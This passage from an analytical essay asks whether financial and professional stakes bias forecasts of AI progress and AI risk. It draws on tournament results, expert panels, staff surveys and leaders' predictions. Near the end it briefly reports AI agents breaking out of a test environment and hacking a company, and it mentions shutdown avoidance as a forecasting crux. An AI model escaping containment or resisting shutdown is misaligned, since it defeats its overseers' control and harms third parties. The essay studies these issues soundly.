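| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The four results weren't independent, because the same surge of investment in language models contributed to all of them. Counted as a single result, they are about 2.5 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The ratio would be about 65 if they were independent.

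The experts with more reason to want fast AI progress were therefore closer to the truth, but they too underestimated that progress, which is the opposite of the error their stake would encourage. Greater knowledge may not explain their accuracy, because domain experts did worse than superforecasters on two climate questions. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from domain experts.

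In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. General optimism about the technology they work on would produce this pattern, whether it came from self-interest, hope or the kind of person who enters the field.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. A stake in AI cannot bias these rules, but the questions also suited them, because many concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

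### Timelines in 2026

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a second group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same kinds of question, and the institute repeats some questions later. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected the agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

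These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. If there is an 80% chance that it does, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. Based on the panel's other figures, it reaches 50% in about 2057. The definition is also strict, requiring a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Company leaders who give much earlier dates often use a looser definition. Because the panel votes on whether AGI exists, experts who staked their reputations on a late date will help decide whether an early one was right.

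Shorter-range questions are more useful for detecting bias. METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how many hours the task takes a human expert. The panel forecast the 80% horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April.

| Group | Expect AI to be good for the US over 20 years | Median year for an eight-hour horizon | Median horizon expected by the end of 2026 |
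|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 69.8% | 2028 | 3.5 hours |
| Experts | 57.5% | 2030 | 3.4 hours |
| Public | 42.0% | 2037 | 3 hours |

The more favorably a group views AI, the faster it expects AI to advance, as wishful thinking would predict. But there are only three groups, and they differ in what they know as well as in what they want. The first results also leave little room for the forecasts to prove too fast. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By then, AI had reached the public's forecast for the end of December and was within half an hour of the other two groups' forecasts, with more than seven months to go.

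Something similar happened in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. If the chance were the same every year, 60% over fifteen years would be about 6% a year, so success within about a year was a surprise. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate the kind of insight whose timing nobody can predict.

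Superforecasters have changed their minds more than experts have. They expected slower AI progress than the experts did in 2022, but slightly faster progress than the experts did in 2026. Panel members who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their estimates of AI's eventual importance on a ten-point scale, superforecasters by 0.39 points and experts by 0.20. If a wish to keep outperforming AI had biased the superforecasters' answers, they should have been slower than the experts to revise them.

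### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

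*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that when each group's answers are put into Anthropic's economic model, the public's imply growth in American output of 5.4% in 2030 at the median, and the staff's imply 17.1%. It also reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI can already do.

Part of the gap in people's forecasts about their own jobs can be explained without bias, because a programmer at Anthropic and a bus driver in Ohio do different work. The gap over a Nobel-level discovery is harder to explain that way, because both groups were forecasting the same thing. Inside knowledge, selection or a stake in AI could each account for it.

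Anthropic's staff may know more about AI than other Americans do. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff but 26% of other Americans said that a task takes them a quarter of the usual time or less with its help. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and that individual employees produced more as they adopted new tools. Sacher and colleagues favour this sort of explanation. They found that in both groups people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that the link was about equally strong in both. So the groups seem to agree on how AI affects employment but differ in their experience of AI. But if they also agree about what AI can do today, the staff's advantage must lie in knowing how fast it is improving,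 or in having seen systems that the company has not released.

If selection explains employees' confidence in rapid AI progress, they would have been confident before they were hired. Nolan describes Anthropic as a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity, and people who thought AI was about to stall are unlikely to have applied. New employees should then be as confident as veterans, and so should applicants the company rejected.

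The third explanation is financial interest. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company began presenting its shares to investors on 10 November, three months after the survey, and Nolan's article shows that it had gone public by the end of the month. If financial interest drives the forecasts, employees with more shares should be more confident than colleagues who do the same work and hold fewer. The answers on unemployment are slight evidence against a deliberate attempt to please investors. A prediction of mass automation may excite investors, but it alarms voters, and a cautious publicist would have left out the predictions about unemployment.

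The published results can't separate these explanations, because they don't divide staff by shareholding, length of service or expectations on joining. Even if the staff turn out to be right, as the progress of 2026 suggests they will, that won't settle the question. They could be right partly because they are hopeful, like the German voters whose hopes made their forecasts more accurate. A better test would be to ask the staff about areas where AI has progressed more slowly than its builders hoped. Accurate forecasts there would point to knowledge, and errors to interest or selection.

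### Company leaders and sceptics on the same terms

AI leaders and sceptics make their most quoted predictions in interviews and articles, without probabilities. These predictions can still be compared by judging each one right or wrong on its plain meaning at its own deadline. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* is the source for the forecasts below of AGI and superhuman AI by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI. AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year* reported the forecast that Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, made in May 2026.

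The best-known sceptic is the psychologist Gary Marcus, who in 2022 challenged Musk to bet on five things Marcus thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029: follow a film, reliably answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of error-free code from a plain description, and turn published mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, believed in AI but doubted that language models would lead to it.

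| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | In early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single person | End of 2025 | Wrong, too early |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong, too early |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | End of 2027 | Open |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI "probably" developed | January 2029 | Open |
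| Clark, May 2026 | AI works with people on a Nobel-winning discovery | May 2027 | Open |
| Marcus, January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | End of 2025 | Right |
| Marcus, May 2022 | AI fails at least three of the five tasks | 2029 | Open, but in trouble |
| LeCun, January 2022 | Text alone will never teach a model that an object on a table moves when the table does | None | Wrong, too late |

Every settled error is in the direction one would expect from the forecaster's stake. Amodei and Musk were too early, and LeCun underrated a method that competed with his own. Chatbots correctly answered questions like his table example within about a year. Amodei's forecast about code missed its date for the industry as a whole, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so he was wrong by months, whereas others had been wrong by decades. Marcus's prediction about the kitchen looks safe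 for now, but he may well lose on the novel and the proofs, and perhaps on the code, and losing all three would be enough to lose the bet.

Four settled predictions are a very small sample, and two of them, Marcus's and Musk's about 2025, were opposite answers to nearly the same question.

As with the forecasts for Trump's second term, events can settle the open predictions early in only one direction. Before the deadlines, they can prove Amodei right or Marcus wrong, but not the reverse, so counting only the predictions settled early favours the optimists. Clark's forecast is hard to score for a different reason. The Nobel committees often wait many years to honour a discovery, and they may not have ruled on any from 2027 when people want to judge his forecast.

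People outside the AI companies can also have a stake in how fast AI advances. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Silver makes his living from forecasts, so a late date suits him. The question isn't settled, but his range looks much too long now that the AI system Preseen has come third in a Metaculus tournament.

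### Forecasters who want an answer soon

Forecasters can also have a stake in when a question resolves. Some questions, such as whether a leader will lose power by December, can resolve early only if the event happens. Impatience inflates forecasts on these questions.

*Time preference effects in forecasting* works out what this does to dates. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event is equally likely at any moment in the next τ years, receives a score when it happens, and values that score less the longer it takes, at a continuous rate of r a year. The best probability to report for the event happening within t years is

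(1 − e^(−rt)) / (1 − e^(−rτ))

An honest forecaster who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years would give a median of 20 years. A forecaster with the same beliefs and no shares in an AI company should report about 16 years if they discount at 2% a year, and about 11 years if they discount at 5%.

Real forecasters seem to do this too, though less drastically. The study examined 2,005 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus and compared those that resolve on a fixed date with those that can resolve early if the event happens. For events that happened 30% of the time, the typical forecast among 202 active forecasters was 32.9% on fixed-date questions and 36.4% on questions that could resolve early. For events that happened 70% of the time, the typical forecast on questions that could resolve early was 79%. The difference between the two kinds of question remained after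 adjustment for topic, and it also appeared when the same person answered both kinds.

Enthusiasm for change could explain a gap like that, so the study looked at a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen. Forecasts on these were too low, which fits impatience for change. A general tendency to overestimate the chance of "yes" would have made them too high. It is harder to rule out that the forecasters expected too much change, because that would also have made these forecasts too low.

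Most of the forecasts in this study were for events less than a year away. The effect should grow with the time until a forecast resolves, which would make forecasts of AGI especially vulnerable. Outside a tournament nobody keeps formal scores, but a public figure who correctly predicts an early date gets the credit as soon as the prediction comes true. A scientist who fears embarrassment more than they want credit will choose a date after they retire. So two people with the same beliefs about AI might announce 2030 and 2050.

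However, impatience can't explain the errors of 2022. The tournament asked for the year in which AI would win Olympiad gold. Impatience should make forecasts earlier on this kind of question, but the forecasts were far too late. Either impatience had little effect or the participants privately expected an even longer wait.

The simplest remedy is to ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date and to score every answer on that date. One tournament question, due to be scored in 2030, asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The remedy works less well for much later dates, since few of the people who gave odds of AGI before 2100 in the 2026 panel will be alive to be scored.

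## Do stakes shape expert estimates of how dangerous AI is?

Experts who differ by a decade or two about when AI will match human abilities can differ a hundredfold about the probability that it will then cause human extinction. Each camp usually attributes the other's estimates to financial interests. Critics of the warnings say that AI companies and safety groups profit from alarm, and critics of the reassurances say that companies and investors profit when people think AI is safe.

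### How far apart the estimates are

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median specialist gave 12% and the median superforecaster gave 2.1%.

AI researchers as a group are closer to the specialists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues. The question about extinction had three versions, and each respondent saw only one.

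| Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 19% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The bottom row is also inconsistent with the top one, since losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways together. No respondent contradicted themselves, but the answers evidently depended on what the question brought to mind. The survey paper cites a more extreme case from the Forecasting Research Institute, in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk fell almost a millionfold when the question came with examples of very unlikely events. Even a weak stake could shift estimates that change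 this easily.

Later surveys have found at least as much concern. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that a 2024 repeat reached 1,580 researchers, over half of whom gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or permanent disempowerment. In 2023, about 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that by November 2026 more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions and samples differ, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. Researchers who want a slowdown are nonetheless asking for less of the work they are paid to do.

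UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of more than 4,000 researchers named a threat to humanity's existence when asked what worried them most about AI. This seems to point the other way, but the two surveys measure different things. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. People on each side of the argument tend to quote the survey that suits them.

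### Company researchers and academics

In the 2023 survey, the median researcher in both industry and academia gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. If working for a company pushed estimates up or down, the two groups' estimates should differ.

This is the most direct published test of a financial stake, but its "industry" category is broad, covering both people at the companies building the most advanced models and people who use AI to sort parcels. Company employees may also feel pulled toward reassurance, because regulation would hurt their employer, and toward alarm, because a dangerous product sounds powerful. If some lean one way and some the other, the median won't show it.

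People who chose to answer may also differ from those who didn't. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them came from the perspective of people who expect doom. In the survey's journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That comparison could reveal a shortage of senior researchers, for example, but not of people who think the subject is silly.

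Respondents' estimates seem to depend more on what they had read and thought about than on who employed them. In the 2023 survey, those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that many had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Only about a fifth had heard of instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and resist shutdown. The experts least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned.

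Field's result could mean that knowing less about AI's dangers makes experts less worried. Selection would explain it equally well, since people who already find a danger plausible are more likely to read about it than people who find it absurd.

### Who profits from alarm?

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon agreed. Several commentators saw this as a business strategy. Ahmadzai (2026), in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, argued that corporations were staging a panic to invite regulation that would protect the powerful rather than the public. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thought the more immediate danger was letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it.

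They are referring to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency that supervises it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in forty years. If governments allow only a few trusted companies to build advanced AI, those companies will face fewer competitors.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar charge against safety researchers in 2023, writing that they are "paid to be doomers". The researchers do have a stake, since donors who stopped believing in the danger would stop paying for work on it. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he has a stake in AI being seen as safe.

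Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has long taken AI risk seriously, replies that researchers outside the big companies are as worried as those inside, and the 2023 medians support him. He adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei was debating how to stop superintelligent AI from destroying humanity in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. Company shares can't have caused a belief he held years before he owned any, but they could still affect when he voices it and what remedies he recommends, including who should be allowed to build AI.

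Critics also point out that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned risks of about 10–25% while continuing to build AI, as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes. This could mean that they don't believe their numbers, or that each of them thinks stopping alone would achieve nothing. Suppose a leader believes the risk is 20% and that rivals would build the same system a few months later. If the leader quits, the risk stays near 20% and the company loses its business. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies described this pressure and asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing every company together.

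Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks this is too lenient on the companies. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, he accuses them of overstating how much of the problem is coordination, and says that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down".

Events in June 2026 also fit badly with the idea that warnings about AI are a plan to win favourable regulation. The US government used export controls to suspend foreign access to two advanced models, both from Anthropic, the company best known for warning about AI's dangers. This doesn't rule out such a plan, since it could have backfired.

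### Who profits from reassurance?

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". On this view, there is reason to distrust people who say that the risk is small or that the company has it under control. Employees who gave video testimony to Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, described the same incentive in individual careers, saying that the laboratories celebrated staff who built new models more than staff who urged caution.

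Researchers may also want to think well of their own work, even if they have no financial stake in AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, turned to warning about AI in 2023 and has suggested that this wish helps explain why he and others took so long to do so.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, is the usual example of an optimist with a stake in AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists his estimate of the risk as under 0.01%, and Alexander notes that he now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. But LeCun dismissed fears of extinction for years before he founded it. If Amodei's record from 2013 clears him of inventing a danger to suit his company, LeCun's record should likewise clear him of dismissing the danger for that reason. His defence is a little weaker, though, because he held a senior post at Meta for most of those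 years.

The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic planned to warn investors, before selling shares to the public, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning proves very little about the company's sincerity, though it is often cited as proof. Investors can sue over dangers a company leaves out, so any company selling shares has a legal reason to list every danger it can think of.

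### Speaking against one's interest

Testimony is harder to dismiss when the witness gives something up to provide it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, which he has put at between 10% and 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He didn't know that OpenAI would later drop the demand.

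Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he added that this was no "marketing stunt" and that executives tone down their fears for the press. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI on human feedback, backed the warning.

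Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, was unimpressed, noting that Coxon was 27 and had worked at Anthropic for four months. Counting his time at OpenAI, though, Coxon had spent three years on such research. The objection would be fair if Coxon had claimed to know Anthropic's secrets, but it has less force against his claim about what his colleagues say to one another.

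These cases are strong evidence that the warnings are sincere and not just marketing, because marketers don't give up their shares. They are much weaker evidence that the danger is large. Suppose the correct estimate is 5%, and a thousand employees make honest guesses that scatter widely around it. Perhaps twenty of them guess 50% or more and resign. The public hears from those twenty, who are sincere and gave up money to leave, but whose estimates are all at least ten times too high.

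Experts who have a stake in alarm about AI but argue against it are harder to find, partly because a safety researcher who decides that the danger is small will probably just change jobs without making the news.

People who leave an AI company also lose one stake and gain others. A former employee who founds a nonprofit to warn about AI needs the warning to stay credible, which makes the views of current employees useful. Neel Nanda, who still works at Google DeepMind, told Palisade that the chance of extinction was at least 10%, and called this "ridiculously high". But Palisade exists to raise concern about AI, and it chose whom to film.

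### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find what divides them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with eleven people worried about AI risk and eleven sceptics. The worried group consisted of specialists recommended by the effective altruism movement and by staff of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for much AI safety work and also paid for this study. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists.

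Over eight weeks the participants read background papers, argued online and by video, and forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

| | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
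| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

All the figures are medians. The small change in estimates had little to do with argument. Six of the worried group lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of the attention AI had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

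The groups also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Sceptics would worry somewhat more after a dangerous result, and the worried group somewhat less after years of safe ones, but the two would remain far apart either way.

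The remaining gap came mostly from beliefs about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. They also thought killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very capable AI, and expected a better response from society. The worried group started instead from the observation that other species have often died out when a cleverer one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans arrived.

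Stakes could still have shaped these beliefs. Both groups gave answers that fit their professional interests. People who fund work on the danger recommended the worried specialists, and superforecasters owe their reputations to not overreacting. Both groups also said they would change their minds if their peers did. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people trust their peers' judgement, but it could also reflect a wish to stay in good standing. They mention motivated reasoning as a possibility but did not test it.

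The sceptics made concessions that someone with an interest in reassurance would avoid, which supports the worldview explanation. They gave severe harm a 30% chance over the longer period, and one remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The explanation also gets support from the 2022 tournament, where nuclear specialists gave nuclear war a 0.55% chance of causing extinction by 2100, against 0.074% from superforecasters. That ratio of about seven is nearly the same as the ratio for AI, although no nuclear company is using the estimate to sell shares. Most of the gap between specialists and superforecasters therefore doesn't seem peculiar to the AI business. A general tendency among specialists to overrate the dangers they study would explain the gap just as well, though Tetlock's nuclear specialists of 1988 and 1997 did not show it.

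### Why nobody can compute the error

The specialists' 3% estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 is 2.6 points above the superforecasters' 0.38%, but as with the opposing camps in the earlier regime example, only outcomes can show who is wrong. If the true chance is 10%, both groups are too low. By contrast, Little was able to show that Bright Line Watch's political scientists were too pessimistic because the events they forecast had either happened or not.

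As with the forecasts of nuclear war, waiting does little to show which group is right. If the worried group spread its final 20% evenly over the 77 years to 2100, a quiet decade would favour the sceptics by a factor of only 1.03. The worried group expects most of the danger to come once AI is more powerful, so quiet early years are even weaker evidence.

Scoring also gives forecasters a stake in their answers. Nobody would survive to be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so a forecaster who cares only about scores should always answer 0%. The tournament tried to avoid this by rewarding people for predicting other participants' answers. This removes the incentive to answer 0%, but it rewards people for predicting the group's view, which may be wrong.

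### Questions that will resolve

Forecasts of smaller harms from AI can be scored. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about several of these harms and published the answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| Question | Median forecasts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Superforecasters 70%, experts 62%, public 35% | Open |
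| US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's first public release on safety grounds | Experts 25% by 2028 and 50% by 2030 | Open, with near misses |
| Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI for 2026 | Experts $25 billion if AI progress is slow, $31 billion if rapid | Due in 2027 |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Experts 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Open |

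The superforecasters were far less worried than the experts about extinction but slightly more pessimistic about a major harm event. A general bias toward reassurance would have lowered both estimates. They seem to be less worried only about events without precedent, as we would expect if they believe the world changes slowly. Those who expect a major harm event give it an even chance of happening by 2035, which makes the overall chance roughly one in three, so this question may be settled long before 2050.

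The question about government restrictions nearly resolved on 12 June, two days after the survey closed, when the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. The controls did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reported in October that OpenAI had since limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Whether a request counts as a restriction depends on the wording of the question.

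The eleven sceptics of 2023 said that demonstrations would sway them more than theory. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This is the kind of evidence the sceptics asked for, but it does not show the specific ability they had said would change their minds, which was surviving and spreading without human help. Nobody seems to have published what they think now.

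The AI questions from the 2022 tournament that have resolved are about what AI can do, and progress was faster than both groups expected. This doesn't settle the dispute over danger, because the 2023 sceptics already thought powerful AI was almost certain by 2100 and still put the chance of catastrophe at about one in a thousand.

These questions can be used to measure the effect of a stake only if forecasters declare theirs in advance. The institute would need to record who holds shares in AI companies, who depends on safety grants for income and who does neither. If shareholders then underestimate the same harms that grant-holders overestimate, the accusations on both sides will have some support.
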